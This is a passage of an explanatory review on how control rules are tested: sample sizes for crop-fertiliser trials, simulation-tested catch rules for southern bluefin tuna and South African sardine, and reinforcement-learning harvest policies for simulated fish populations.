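"No significant difference" can mean that a trial was too small. At one site in 2025–26, the recommended plan saved 70 kg of nitrogen per hectare. If a kilogram of nitrogen costs as much as 5 kg of grain, the saving is worth 0.35 tonnes of grain per hectare, and a yield loss of about 6% would cancel it. A useful trial therefore has to be able to detect a yield difference of about 5%.

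Suppose that plots under the same treatment vary by 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% difference at the 5% significance level, each arm of the trial needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (15/5)² ≈ 141 plots.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. Showing that two treatments are equivalent to within 5%, which is closer to what a fertiliser-saving policy is meant to achieve, takes slightly more plots, about 154. Real plots can also vary more than this calculation assumes. *Sensor feedback system enables automated deficit irrigation scheduling for cotton* reports yields that varied by 19% at one irrigation level in Texas, which would raise the requirement from 141 plots to 227.

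With four plots per arm, the same formula gives a detectable difference of about 30%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their confidence intervals were wide and that they did not test for equivalence. Their published P value for the site that saved 70 kg implies plot variation of about 15% and a 95% interval for the yield difference of roughly −19% to +24% relative to standard practice. That interval includes a loss three times the size of the saving.

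Planting 141 plots in one year would still leave the weather to chance, because all of them get the same spring. Suppose the policy's true effect on yield varies between seasons with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With S seasons and n plots per arm in each, the standard error of the average effect is

√(5²/S + 2 × 15²/(nS)).

| Design | Plots per arm in total | Standard error (percentage points) |
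| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 season, 141 plots | 141 | 5.3 |
| 1 season, 1,000 plots | 1,000 | 5.0 |
| 5 seasons, 28 plots each | 140 | 2.9 |
| 10 seasons, 14 plots each | 140 | 2.4 |

Spreading the original number of plots over five seasons nearly halves the error, while planting seven times as many plots in one season barely reduces it. A trial would need at least eight seasons to have the same 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 5%, however many plots it had.

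Rare bad seasons are even harder to test for. Wang and colleagues checked their model against 53 seasons of Broadbalk, a long-running wheat experiment at Rothamsted in England. In the median season, following the recommendation would have yielded 0.13 tonnes of grain per hectare less than applying the best possible amount of nitrogen. In 2002 and 2022, the shortfall would have been 2 to 3 tonnes per hectare. If two seasons in 53 are that bad, a three-year trial has only an 11% chance of including one.

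### Shortening the wait

Testing a policy on many farms at once covers more soils, managers and local weather. In six English wheat fields that Wang and colleagues cite, the national guide recommended 190 to 210 kg of nitrogen per hectare, while the most profitable amounts ranged from 10 to 322 kg. A trial on one farm could miss nearly all of that variation. But a drought can cover a whole country, so a trial on a hundred English farms in one year provides little more evidence about differences between seasons than a trial on one farm. Farms in different climates would help more, if the policy is meant for those climates.

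Broadbalk's records cover many seasons and are better than hospital records for testing a dosing rule, because the experimenters grew wheat at five to seven nitrogen rates side by side every year. They did not give a crop more nitrogen because it was growing poorly, so an analyst can estimate the yield from almost any total dose. But an analyst can't use the records to evaluate a policy that changes its dose every week, because nobody tried those sequences. The second experiment that Wang and colleagues used, with 43 seasons at Woburn, tested the model on a different soil but in the same regional climate.

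Training or testing on several crop models, as Kallenberg and colleagues suggest, can expose a policy that depends on one model's quirks. Fisheries scientists test catch rules in a similar way. Solow and colleagues offer a less demanding version that randomly varies a single model's parameters, soils and weather during training. This helps when the parameters are wrong, but not when the model omits a process. Using several models doesn't help either if they all omit the same process. If none of them includes weeds, for example, they can't show how a policy would perform in a weedy field.

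Developers can also limit how far a policy may depart from local practice, so that less depends on the model being right. Wang and colleagues pulled their predicted yields towards a long-run average, more strongly where the model was uncertain, and then shifted the recommended amount of nitrogen by a correction set for each fertiliser price. Neither step reduced the loss on its own. Together they cut the typical loss by 24% at both Broadbalk and Woburn, though neither improvement was statistically significant. In the 1976 drought, they nearly doubled the loss at Woburn, from 0.26 to 0.47 tonnes per hectare. Wang and colleagues also barred the language model from exceeding the planned nitrogen total. This cap limits pollution but does not prevent the model from recommending too little nitrogen, the likely cause of the low protein in 2025. The agronomist's review caught a different mistake,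 in which the language model had applied advice for animal-feed wheat to a milling crop.

Ding's controller switches to the conventional irrigation method when a proposed dose looks unsafe. However, it judges safety with the same soil model used to train the policy, so an error in that model could both cause a bad dose and make it look safe. A second check, based directly on readings from the moisture sensors under the trees, could catch some of those errors the next day.

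## Southern bluefin tuna: a catch-setting rule tested on many models

The controller is a fixed formula rather than a learned system. It has guided the worldwide catch limit for southern bluefin tuna since 2011, about twice as long as Control-IQ has been on sale. The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) sets the limit and divides it among its members, which include Australia, Japan and Indonesia.

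Fisheries scientists call such a formula a management procedure. It turns specified monitoring data into a catch limit, and the countries agree on it before they know what the data will be. The traditional approach is to build the best available model of the stock, calculate a catch limit from it, and argue about the result again at each new assessment.

There is no second population of southern bluefin tuna on which to test a catch formula, and the real one responds slowly. Preece, Davies and colleagues (2025) explain in *Impacts of changes to the gene-tagging program* that boats take most southern bluefin before they are old enough to breed, and that the fish do not reach peak fertility until about age 17. If few young fish survive this year, the effect on the spawning stock may not appear for 10 to 15 years. Researchers therefore have to do most of the testing in simulation.

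### Anchovies and whales

The testing method, management strategy evaluation, dates from the 1980s. According to *Management strategy evaluation*, by Punt, Butterworth and colleagues, South Africa was the first to choose a working catch rule this way, for anchovy. The International Whaling Commission took up the method in the late 1980s and developed it in great detail for commercial whaling. But its moratorium on commercial whaling continued, and by 2008 only Norway had set catches with the resulting rule, using a variant for minke whales.

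South Africa therefore supplied much of the early evidence from real use. In *Some Lessons from Implementing Management Procedures*, Butterworth (2008) reports that since the late 1990s South African decision-makers had changed a rule's recommendation only when new scientific information justified it. Butterworth, who helped design the rules, suspects this was partly luck, because politicians were busy during those years deciding who should hold fishing rights.

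### How the tests work

A management strategy evaluation goes through these steps:

1. Managers state their aims, such as rebuilding the stock and keeping catches steady, and scientists turn each aim into a number they can calculate.
2. The scientists build a set of operating models, which are simulated versions of the fish stock and its fishery. They fit each one to the real historical data. The models differ on points that the data can't settle, such as how many fish die of natural causes.
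3. Each model produces artificial monitoring data, with errors like those in real surveys.
4. The rule uses these data to set a catch. The model removes that many fish, simulates the stock's response and produces the next data. This loop runs for decades of simulated time, and the scientists repeat it many times with different random events.
5. They tune the rule, for instance by changing how sharply it responds to a falling survey, until the results meet the agreed target.
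6. They try the tuned rule on harsher and less likely models, known as robustness tests.

In the fourth step, the rule receives only data that the real fishery would supply, never the true number of simulated fish. This prevents the problem with some of the crop policies in the previous section, which relied on simulated values that no farmer could measure.

An invented example shows why feedback matters more than finding the right model. Suppose a stock weighs 100,000 tonnes and boats take 8,000 tonnes a year. Two models fit the data equally well. In one, the stock grows by 10% a year before fishing, and in the other by 4%.

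| Catch rule | If growth is 10% | If growth is 4% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always take 8,000 tonnes | Stock grows | No fish left after 18 years |
| Cut the catch by 10% after each year of decline | Stock grows, and the catch is never cut | Decline stops after 9 years, at 83,000 tonnes |

The second rule works in both models, so managers don't need to know which is true. If they instead chose the 10% model as the best available and fixed the catch to suit it, the result would be good if that model was true, but they would wipe out the stock if the other was. Punt and colleagues point out that the opposite mistake is also possible. A forecast that holds catches constant exaggerates the danger because it ignores the cuts managers would make in response to bad news.

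The example assumes perfect counts. With noisy counts, the rule would sometimes cut catches unnecessarily and sometimes miss a real decline, so the artificial data need realistic errors. But Butterworth cites a finding that wrong assumptions about a stock's structure, such as treating two separate populations as one, usually harm a rule's performance more than noise does. A rule therefore needs to be tested on different models, as well as on repeated runs of the same model with different noise.

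Scientists usually put the more plausible models into a reference set, which they use to tune the rule, and the rest into the robustness tests. Butterworth writes that the fishing industry and conservation groups contest the reference set vigorously because catches for the next few years depend on it. In South Africa, the robustness tests counted only informally, and delays in agreeing on the models sometimes left time for only the most important tests. Scientists also weight the models largely by judgement, whereas American duck managers update their weights every year.

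### The Bali and Cape Town Procedures

CCSBT's first rule, the Bali Procedure, ran from 2011 and used an aerial survey of young tuna as one of its inputs. In 2015 the commission decided to cancel the survey for lack of money, and it ended in 2018. The rule could not run without the survey, so the commission replaced it with the Cape Town Procedure in 2019, although the stock was recovering.

The Cape Town Procedure uses three kinds of data, each about a different part of the population.

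Gene tagging counts two-year-olds. Scientists catch about 5,000 of them off southern Australia, take a tissue sample from each for its DNA, and release them. A year later they take samples from about 10,000 three-year-olds in the commercial harvest and look for matches. If m fish match, the estimated number of two-year-olds is

N = (number tagged × number sampled later) / m.

With 25 matches, the estimate is 5,000 × 10,000 / 25 = 2 million fish. The relative error with m matches is roughly 1/√m, or 20% here. The programme aims for 25% or less, which requires at least 16 matches. The rule averages the last five years of estimates and gives more weight to those with more matches.

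Close-kin genetics estimates the number of adults. Every young tuna has two parents, so if there are A equally fertile adults, the chance that a particular adult is the parent of a particular juvenile is 2/A. Suppose scientists compare the DNA of 2,000 adults with that of 5,000 juveniles, making 10 million comparisons, and find 10 parent-offspring pairs. The estimate is then 2 million adults. The real calculation also accounts for some fish producing far more young than others, and it uses half-siblings, which are juveniles that share one parent.

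The third input is catch per unit effort, which is how much tuna Japanese longline boats catch for a given amount of fishing. It should rise when there are more fish, but it can also rise when the boats move to better fishing grounds.

Every three years, the procedure combines these data into a catch limit for the next three-year period. It can raise the limit by at most 3,000 tonnes at a time. CCSBT's scientists adjusted the rule until the stock reached 30% of its unfished level by 2035 in half of the simulated futures. Because they chose that 50% chance of success as a target, the informative test results are the catches the rule allows along the way and its performance on models not used in the tuning.

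The rule responds slowly. When CCSBT ran it in 2025, the latest count of two-year-olds was from 2023, and the resulting limit applies until the end of 2029.

### The yearly check for exceptional circumstances

Testing supports a catch-setting rule only within the range of conditions tested. CCSBT calls observations or events outside that range "exceptional circumstances", and its scientific committee checks for them every year. Preece, Davies and Hillary (2025), in *Evaluation of exceptional circumstances*, describe three steps. The committee first compares new data, catches and fishing practices with the assumptions used in the tests to decide whether exceptional circumstances exist. It then judges how severe they are and what actions to consider. Finally, it follows agreed guidelines on whether and how to change the catch limit.

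The range for the rule's input data is the middle 95% of the values the operating models predicted, so about one observation in 20 should fall outside it even if the models are right. The committee compares several data series each year. With five independent series, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 23%. An alarm therefore cannot automatically cancel the limit, and the second step has to rely on judgement.

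In 2025, the committee received two papers that interpreted the same catch-rate index differently. The index's 2024 value was the highest since the series began in 1969. In the Australian paper, Preece and colleagues put the value at the edge of the tested range and considered it "as, or on the edge of" an exceptional circumstance. In the Japanese paper, *A check of operating model predictions*, Takahashi and Itoh (2025) found that it "barely lies within" the range and concluded that there was no exceptional circumstance. Both papers recommended leaving the catch limits unchanged.

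The papers agree on where the point lies, so they differ less than their conclusions suggest. The Australian paper gives more weight to the reasons for doubting the index. Japanese boats have been fishing in fewer places and at fewer times, so statisticians must estimate the catch rate for the places and times not fished. In an invented example, boats that used to fish ten squares of ocean now fish only the best three, where they catch four tuna per thousand hooks. If the other seven squares would yield one each, the true average is 1.9, but a method that fills the gaps with the rate from the fished squares gives 4. Preece and colleagues report that the method used for the index did estimate high catch rates in unfished areas from 2022 to 2024. Boats may also have begun to keep or target more small fish, which would raise the index too.

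In 2019, an unusually high index value for 2018 had already counted as an exceptional circumstance, and further analysis traced it to the treatment of these gaps. The yearly check thus led CCSBT to adopt a new index in 2022, after more simulation tests. But Takahashi and Itoh compare the new index with a range that the 2019 models predicted for the old one, so "barely inside" is less exact than it sounds. They could not retrieve the 2019 predictions for the close-kin data, so they used predictions from models refitted in 2023 to most of the same data, which makes that part of the check easier to pass.

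In 2025 the committee declared an exceptional circumstance because of cuts to gene tagging. CCSBT's *Chairman's report of the Thirtieth Meeting of the Extended Scientific Committee* (2025) shows that the committee kept the 2026 limit of 20,647 tonnes and recommended 23,647 tonnes a year for 2027 to 2029, the largest increase the rule allows. In 2026 the committee declared another exceptional circumstance because the catch-rate index for 2025 was so high. CCSBT reports that the committee considered the risk to the stock low because the trend was upward, and did not change its advice. The commission then adopted the 23,647-tonne limit.

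An unexpectedly high index is less alarming than an unexpectedly low one only if it is accurate. Preece and colleagues had noted in 2025 that this index was the main reason for the recommended increase. If gaps in the data have inflated it, the boats will take an extra 3,000 tonnes a year because of a statistical error, and the rising trend offers no reassurance because it comes from the same index.

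There are better reasons to think the risk is low. Gene tagging, which does not depend on where the boats go, also showed an upward trend in young fish. The new limit is below the estimated maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch the stock could support indefinitely. CCSBT puts that yield at 32,529 tonnes, with a range of 26,400 to 39,381. The catch-rate index is also an input to that estimate, so the two are not fully independent. The 3,000-tonne cap also limits how much damage one bad index can do before the rule runs again in 2028.

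### Cutting the data that the rule needs

In 2024 the commission reduced the budget for gene tagging in 2025 and 2026. Preece and colleagues report that this cut the scientists' time at sea from 20 days to 12. In 2025 the scientists tagged 3,700 fish, missing the target of 5,000 for the third year in a row. The plan for 2026 had no tagging, so the newest estimate will be missing when the procedure runs in 2028. A fixed ceiling of 10,000 harvest samples also stops the scientists from making up for a poor tagging season by sampling more harvested fish the next year.

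The formula for gene tagging shows how these cuts interact with the recovery:

| Two-year-olds in the sea | Fish tagged | Expected matches | Relative error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 million | 5,000 | 25 | 20% |
| 2 million | 3,700 | 18.5 | 23% |
| 3 million | 5,000 | 17 | 24% |
| 3 million | 3,700 | 12 | 28% |

The commission was funding less tagging, although a recovering stock needs more to keep the same precision. Either fewer tags or more fish alone would keep the error just within the 25% target, but the two together would exceed it. Real errors are likely to be somewhat larger, because the formula assumes that tagged fish mix perfectly with the others.

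The rule can still be used when there is an occasional gap in the data, as in 2020, when bad weather, scarce fish and the pandemic prevented tagging. Preece and colleagues argue that a decision to stop collecting data, by contrast, changes the rule into one that nobody has tested. They say that if such changes continue, CCSBT will need to develop and test a new rule, which usually takes at least four years. In simulations from 2015, removing the data on young fish probably delayed rebuilding and reduced average catches.

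Past gaps have also come at bad times. The aerial survey was interrupted in the late 1990s, just as several of the worst years on record for young tuna began. The fish that went uncounted in 2020 were four years old in 2022, when the catch-rate index was very high, so the scientists had no count of that age group to check the index against.

The whaling commission built an incentive into its rule to prevent this. More frequent or thorough surveys lead to larger catch limits, and if too many years pass without a survey, the limit shrinks step by step. Countries that want to catch more therefore have a reason to pay for data. CCSBT cut the monitoring budget for tuna in 2024 and received the maximum increase in the catch limit in 2025. Its scientific committee strongly recommended restoring the monitoring programme and funding it long term, and CCSBT plans a full review of the procedure in 2027.

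### How much of the recovery is due to the rule?

CCSBT measures the stock by its total reproductive output as a share of what an unfished stock would produce. This total counts fish of each age according to how much they contribute to breeding.

| Estimate | Share of unfished level | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low point in 2009 | 10% | – |
| 2020 assessment | 20% | – |
| 2023 assessment | 23% | 21–29% |
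| 2026 assessment | 28% | 21–37% |

CCSBT's summary of the 2026 assessment labels the last range inconsistently, as does the Japanese version. The text calls it a 95% credible interval, but a note to the table gives the bounds as the 10th and 90th percentiles, which would make it an 80% interval. If the note is right, there is a one-in-ten chance that the stock is below 21%, and a true 95% interval would run from about 18% to 43%. Under either label, the lower end is no higher than in 2023. The long rise from 10% is convincing, but the last two assessments alone would not prove that the stock is still growing.

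CCSBT now projects that the stock will reach the 30% target by 2028, seven years early. The stock is rebuilding under the rule, as projected in the tests, but faster than expected.

The procedure seems to have played a smaller role than Australia's Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry implies by crediting it with the recovery. The stock was at its lowest in 2009, two years before the procedure existed, and the scientific committee had called for substantial catch cuts in 2006 and again in 2009. Breeding tuna are mostly at least ten years old, so nearly all the breeders in the 2020 assessment had hatched before the procedure began, and it could only have affected how many of them survived the fishery.

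Reported catches were also below the rule's limit in every year from 2017 to 2024, by about 1,000 tonnes a year on average, according to Takahashi and Itoh. A drop in illegal fishing may matter even more. In 2006, CCSBT had evidence that boats had under-reported their catches for 10 to 20 years, and dealing with this delayed work on the first procedure. If much of that hidden catch then stopped, pressure on the stock fell by more than the official figures show. More young fish have also survived in recent years than in the early 2000s, for reasons that may have little to do with management.

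Pacific bluefin tuna, a related species and a rough comparison, shows that a depleted tuna stock can recover without a simulation-tested rule if countries catch fewer fish. *Pacific bluefin tuna will get some help* (De Augustinis, 2026) reports that the species had fallen to 2.6% of its historic population a decade ago and has since recovered substantially under a rebuilding plan. The commission for the eastern Pacific adopted a management procedure for it only in September 2026, after ten years of work. The western commission has adopted the same procedure, to start in January 2027 (Ligaiula, 2026, *WCPFC23 adopts new management rules for Pacific bluefin tuna*).

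The southern bluefin rule probably had most of its effect after the early cuts, by limiting catch increases as the fish returned and sparing the countries a new argument over catches every three years. Researchers could estimate how much the rule contributed to the recovery by rerunning the operating models from 2011 with the same numbers of young fish but different catches, such as those that members were asking for at the time. Without that comparison, the recovery shows only that the population can rebuild under the rule, and it is evidence from a single population.

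### South African sardine

Butterworth reports, without giving a count, that in the major South African fisheries under management procedures, exceptional circumstances occurred more often than the simulations had predicted. The sardine stock left the range of the tests, and its data show one way the models were wrong.

The models used to choose the 2002 and 2004 sardine rules assumed a natural death rate for adults of 0.4 a year, so 67% would survive a year without fishing. Scientists could not tell that this rate was too low until the stock fell rapidly from a peak. The decline gave them much better information about the death rate, and in the 2007 assessment they doubled it to 0.8, or 45% survival. At the new rate, 9% of the fish would survive three years without fishing, rather than 30%. Butterworth does not blame the catch rule for the decline, because sardine numbers swing widely even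 without fishing, but the tests had led managers to underestimate how fast the stock could fall.

The scientists also had to change their definition of acceptable risk. They had defined it as the chance of the stock dropping below a set level, but a stock with larger natural swings will drop below that level more often even if nobody fishes. They therefore adjusted the permitted probability so that fishing shifted the stock's expected range by about the same proportion as before. This change was biologically reasonable, but it also relaxed a criterion after new data made it harder to meet, which Oreskes and colleagues had warned about.

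The 2008 sardine rule included a plan for a collapse. Over a range of low stock sizes, it holds the catch at a minimum that keeps the industry running. This minimum takes a larger share of the stock as the stock shrinks. For example, a catch of 100,000 tonnes would be 10% of a million-tonne stock but 20% of a 500,000-tonne stock. Below a further threshold, exceptional circumstances apply. The usual limits on how fast the catch can fall are lifted, and the catch falls with the square of the stock, so halving the stock cuts the catch to a quarter. Scientists can simulate this emergency response in advance, so managers don't have to invent one during a crisis.

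Butterworth attributes the frequent exceptions to the fact that scientists base the range of the tests mainly on a stock's past behavior, which may change. Other tuna scientists had suggested testing against a wider range. Butterworth replied that this would produce more cautious rules with lower catches, and that the industry would object to an arbitrary choice of how much wider to go. He thinks a rule that everyone accepts is worth having some extra exceptions. That may be the right choice, but it makes the tested range partly a political compromise, and the predicted frequency of exceptions is likely to be too low.

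A model can also include a process but represent it incorrectly. Managers of Pacific sardine off North America used a simulation-tested rule from 1998 to 2012. Punt and colleagues report that the rule needed revising when new data changed the estimated link between ocean conditions and the survival of young fish.

South African hake, which also has a simulation-tested rule, may be the next case. Ross-Gillespie, Butterworth and Maphumulo (2025), in *Update to the hake Reference Case Operating Model*, estimate that the deep-water species has been declining since 2020 but is still 15% above the level that would give the maximum sustainable yield. The decline is hard to confirm because no research survey took place in 2025, and the latest commercial catch rates rose on the west coast but fell on the south coast. The update also corrected the previous year's model, which had accidentally used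 the wrong version of the catch records, but this made almost no difference to the results.

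## Learned harvest rules for simulated fish populations

People wrote the catch rules for tuna and sardine, then used simulation to tune them and choose between them. Some ecologists now use reinforcement learning to find the rule itself. Their results so far come from simulated fish, so the results show how a learned rule performs when the model it was trained on is right.

### Where exact optimisation fails

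For a simple enough stock, a mathematician can work out the best harvest rule. Suppose a population of size X grows by rX(1 − X/K) a year, where r is its maximum growth rate and K is the largest population its habitat can support. Growth is fastest at X = K/2, so the rule that gives the largest long-run catch is to catch everything above K/2 and nothing below it. Biologists call this constant escapement, because the same number of fish escape the nets each year.

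Dynamic programming, the standard exact method for harder problems, works through a table of every state the population could be in. The table has a billion entries for three species with 1,000 possible sizes each, and 10²⁰ entries for 20 age groups with ten possible sizes each. Surveys also show only part of the state, with errors, so the best decision may depend on all past surveys.

Management strategy evaluation, the simulation testing behind the tuna rule, can handle complicated models, but it compares only the rules that analysts propose. Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Inform Harvest Control Rule Design*, point out that these rules are usually based on the total weight of the stock, sometimes because the law requires it. A stock of many small fish can weigh the same as a stock of a few large ones, and a manager might want to treat the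 two differently. RL can search a much wider range of rules, including ones that use several measurements.

A sensible first check is to test the learning method on a problem with a known solution. Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, trained a policy on a simulated one-species stock. Over 100 simulated runs, the policy's total reward was indistinguishable from that of the best possible rule. It caught slightly too little when the stock was large, which was rare in training. But in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), an older method called Q-learning fell far short of the exact solution for a simulated one-species fishery.

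### Walleye in Alberta

At about 30 lakes in Alberta, Canada, anglers enter a lottery for special licences to keep walleye, a popular sport fish. Managers set the catch limits from net surveys each autumn. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues adapted an existing model of these populations, with 20 age classes. In most simulated years, the number of young fish is between about half and double what the breeding stock would normally produce. But each year has a 2.5% chance of being a bumper year, with 10 to 30 times the normal number, and bumper years supply about a third of all young fish.

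Each year, a simulated survey estimates the weight of the stock and the average weight of a fish, with a typical error of 10%. The rule then sets the share of the stock that anglers may take. The researchers scored each rule on three separate objectives:

- Total catch, by weight.
- Steady catch, which raises each year's catch to the power 0.6 before adding. Two years with a catch of 1 score 2, while a catch of 2 followed by nothing scores 1.5.
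- Trophy fishing, which counts only fish more than ten years old.

The researchers compared four kinds of rule. The simplest takes a constant share of the stock every year, about 13% for the first two objectives and 8% for trophy fishing. The Canadian government's default rule takes the same share when the stock is large, reduces it when the stock is smaller, and stops fishing below a set level. The third rule has the same shape as the default, but the researchers optimised its three numbers by computer. The fourth is a neural network trained by RL. One version uses only the stock's weight, and another also uses average fish weight.

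The scores are averages over 500 simulations of 1,000 years each:

| Rule | Total catch | Steady catch | Trophy fishing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant share | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Default rule | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| Default shape, optimised | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| Network, stock weight only | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| Network, stock and fish weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

For total catch, the neural networks did no better than a rule with three numbers. The paper treats nearly all the scores in the first column as equal because they lie within one standard deviation of each other. That standard deviation, about 25, measures how much scores vary by chance from one simulated millennium to the next. The averages are accurate to about 1, so the optimised rule's 6.5% advantage over a constant share is real within the model, although a manager with 20 years of data from one lake could not detect it.

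Using fish weight as an input made a large difference only for trophy fishing, where the network that used it scored 32% more than the next-best rule. After a year with unusually many young fish, average weight drops, and the network stops or reduces fishing while they grow. Roughly 8 to 15 years later, it allows a short burst of heavy fishing, in one case taking about 75% of the stock in a year. Carl Walters, a co-author of the study, had shown in 1969 that such pulses can be the best strategy when anglers can't avoid killing small fish. However, the trophy objective doesn't reward steady harvests, and anglers might not accept a lake that is closed for years at a time.

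The researchers had expected fish weight to help with all three objectives. They found that it didn't, but this result is less certain because the table contains signs that the optimisation stopped before finding the best rules. A network can ignore fish weight, so adding it as an input should never lower the best achievable score, but the steady-catch score fell from 402 to 391. The optimised three-number rule can also imitate a constant share, yet for trophy fishing it scored 8% less than a constant share did. The computer had tried only 70 combinations of the three numbers.

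### Two species to catch and a predator to protect

Real fisheries often catch several species that affect each other. *Pretty Darn Good Control* (Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, 2023) tested learned policies on four models of increasing complexity, against two rules: constant escapement and taking a constant share, both tuned on the same model. Each run lasted 200 years but ended early, with a penalty, if any species fell below 0.05. The natural range was about 0.5 to 1.

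| Model | Result |
| --- | --- |
| One species | Learned policy matched constant escapement; constant share did considerably worse |
| Three species, one caught | All performed about equally |
| Three species, two caught | Learned policy did best, then constant share |
| The same, with one species' growth rate halving over 100 years | Learned policy did best, then constant share |

The learned policy gained most when boats caught two species. In these models, an unfished predator eats both species, and most runs that ended early did so because the predator had nearly died out. The learned policy reduced fishing when the predator became scarce. The two simpler rules could not do this because they did not use predator numbers. Taking a smaller constant share also protected the predator but considerably reduced the catch.

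So the advantage may come from the extra measurement rather than the neural network. The walleye results also suggest this, because the network clearly beat the simple rules only when it was also given fish weight. Neither study tried a simple rule with the same inputs, such as constant escapement with a higher threshold when predators are scarce. The 2023 study also assumed that managers can count all three species perfectly. In practice, someone would have to pay to survey the predator, which has no commercial value.

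### Tipping points

Some ecosystems change little as conditions worsen, until they pass a threshold and collapse. Restoring the conditions from just before the collapse may not bring the ecosystem back. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues simulated such an ecosystem, with a number representing environmental stress that starts at 0.19 and rises every year. The ecosystem collapses at about 0.215 and recovers only if stress falls to 0.165. Managers can reduce the stress, but the cost rises with the square of the effort, so doing two years' work in one year costs twice as much as spreading it evenly over two.

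The comparison strategy spent just enough each year to stop stress from rising. This kept the ecosystem close to the threshold, and random variation eventually pushed most of the 100 runs over it. The learned policy spent heavily at the start to move the ecosystem away from the threshold, and spent more whenever it came near again. Some runs still collapsed, and the policy rescued most of them. In three of the 100 runs, the ecosystem had declined so far that the policy stopped spending on it.

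This shows that RL can find a sensible strategy when nobody knows the best one, but the comparison strategy was easy to beat. The researchers didn't test slightly higher fixed spending, which would also have moved the ecosystem away from the threshold. Because of its high early costs, the learned policy took about 200 simulated years to overtake the fixed strategy, far longer than any field trial could last.

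The simulator contained the tipping point, so the policy could cross it repeatedly in training and learn from the result. Real managers usually have data only from the safe side of a tipping point. Boettiger, Mangel and Munch (2014), in *Avoiding tipping points in fisheries management through Gaussian Process Dynamic Programming*, tested this case with 40 years of simulated data from a stock that dies out if it falls below a threshold. They fitted several models to the data, and all of them fitted well. The Ricker model, which is simpler and has no threshold, scored best on two of the three standard statistical criteria, and the third barely distinguished between the models. When the researchers applied the best harvest rule for the Ricker model to the simulated stock, the stock consistently crashed.

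A more flexible statistical model, a Gaussian process, avoided this. Its predictions become more uncertain further from the data, so the harvest rule based on it kept the stock near sizes that managers had already observed. The rule came close to the best possible result across 96 scenarios. An RL policy trained on the Ricker model would have lacked this protection, because its simulated stock would have recovered every time.

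### Could trial and error replace models?

Adaptive management uses the results of each decision to choose between rival models of a natural system. In *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions*, Chapman, Xu and colleagues (2023) argue that it has been held back by its need for models simple enough to optimise exactly. For example, planners on the Tallapoosa River in the United States had to balance many species, a hydropower dam and recreation, but they reduced the problem to three possible states of the river and four ways of releasing water.

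Chapman and colleagues suggest "model-free" RL as an alternative. Such an algorithm tries actions, observes the rewards and adjusts its policy, much as an experienced manager lowers a quota after a bad year. It doesn't predict what the ecosystem will do next, so it could work where the data are not enough to determine which model is right.

Learning these rules takes far more experience than real lakes can supply. Each walleye network trained for 6 million simulated years, which Alberta's 30 lakes together would take 200,000 years to match. Even one fair test of the trophy rule would take decades, because a lake has a 60% chance of going 20 years without a bumper year, and the burst of fishing comes about a decade after one.

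Learning by trial and error also involves making mistakes. The software starts a new simulated stock when one dies out, but the loss of a real stock in a lake may be permanent. Walters has long argued that managers would learn far more about a newly fished stock by first fishing it down to a very low level and then letting it recover. Boettiger and colleagues agree that managers would learn more this way, but call the policy "rather risky" if there might be a tipping point.

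A controller could also learn from historical records, but few ecosystems have enough of them, and they have the same weaknesses as hospital records. Chapman and colleagues cite a sepsis policy estimated to reduce deaths by 1.8–3.7%, but that estimate comes from past records, not a trial.

In practice, "model-free" learning still depends on a model. The algorithm doesn't use the simulator's equations directly, but they generate all the data it learns from. If the simulated population has no tipping point, the policy will be as wrong about tipping points as a rule calculated from those equations. RL can, however, use more realistic simulators than exact methods can handle, and can train one policy on many of them. Chapman and colleagues recommend training on many simulators because policies trained in only one rarely cope with even small changes. The walleye and three-species studies each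 trained a policy on one model at a time.

### What a learned rule would need before use

The most useful next test would be to train a rule on one model and try it, without retraining, on others. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues randomly varied the parameters of their most complex model, and the learned policies kept their average advantage over constant escapement. The largest changes were drawn with a standard deviation of 20%, so a few parameters may have changed by as much as 60%. But they trained a new policy for each version of the model. The training method therefore works on many similar models, but the results don't show whether a trained rule would still work if its own model were wrong. For walleye, a harder test would be a model in which bumper years stop, or one in which adults die twice as fast as assumed, as turned out to be the case for South African sardine.

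Replaying past data provides weaker evidence. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues calculated the quotas that their one-species policy would have set for Argentine hake between 1986 and 2014, while the stock was declining. The quotas were well below the actual catches in most years, and the policy would eventually have closed the fishery. The recorded stock sizes reflect the catches that boats actually took, so nobody knows how the hake would have responded to smaller ones, though the lower quotas seem wise in hindsight.

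A rule also has to be readable if countries or anglers are to agree on it in advance. This is easier for fisheries than for most uses of neural networks because there are so few inputs. A table with 20 levels of stock weight and 20 of fish weight would describe the walleye network closely in 400 numbers. Better still, researchers could use the network as a source of ideas for simpler rules. The trophy network, for example, suggests leaving the fish alone until their average weight passes a set level, then fishing hard for a few years. If that rule scored close to 127, managers would not need the network. They would also know whom to hold responsible for the rule, which Chapman and colleagues worry would be unclear with a policy learned by trial and error.

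Learned rules are least trustworthy when a stock is very small. In the one-species model of the 2023 study, the trained policy allowed heavy fishing at some very low stock sizes, where it should have allowed none. Early in training, when a simulated stock was about to die out, catching the last fish had earned a reward. Under later policies, the stock almost never fell that low, so training did not correct the mistake. The mistake barely affected the average score because such low stocks were also rare in the test runs.

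A fixed limit that stops all fishing below a certain stock size would override this mistake. The walleye table gives a rough idea of how much the limit would lower the scores, because the default rule is the constant share with reduced fishing at low stock sizes. The reduction lowered total catch by 4%, the trophy score by 5% and the steady-catch score by 9%. It brings no benefit in that model, since small walleye populations always recover well if fishing stops. The limit would protect the fish if the model is wrong about that recovery, so simulations on the same model will always show the losses without the benefit.

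### Machines that act on wild animals

As of late 2026, there appears to be no public record of a learned policy setting the harvest of a wild population. The nearest examples are machines that recognise individual animals and act on them.

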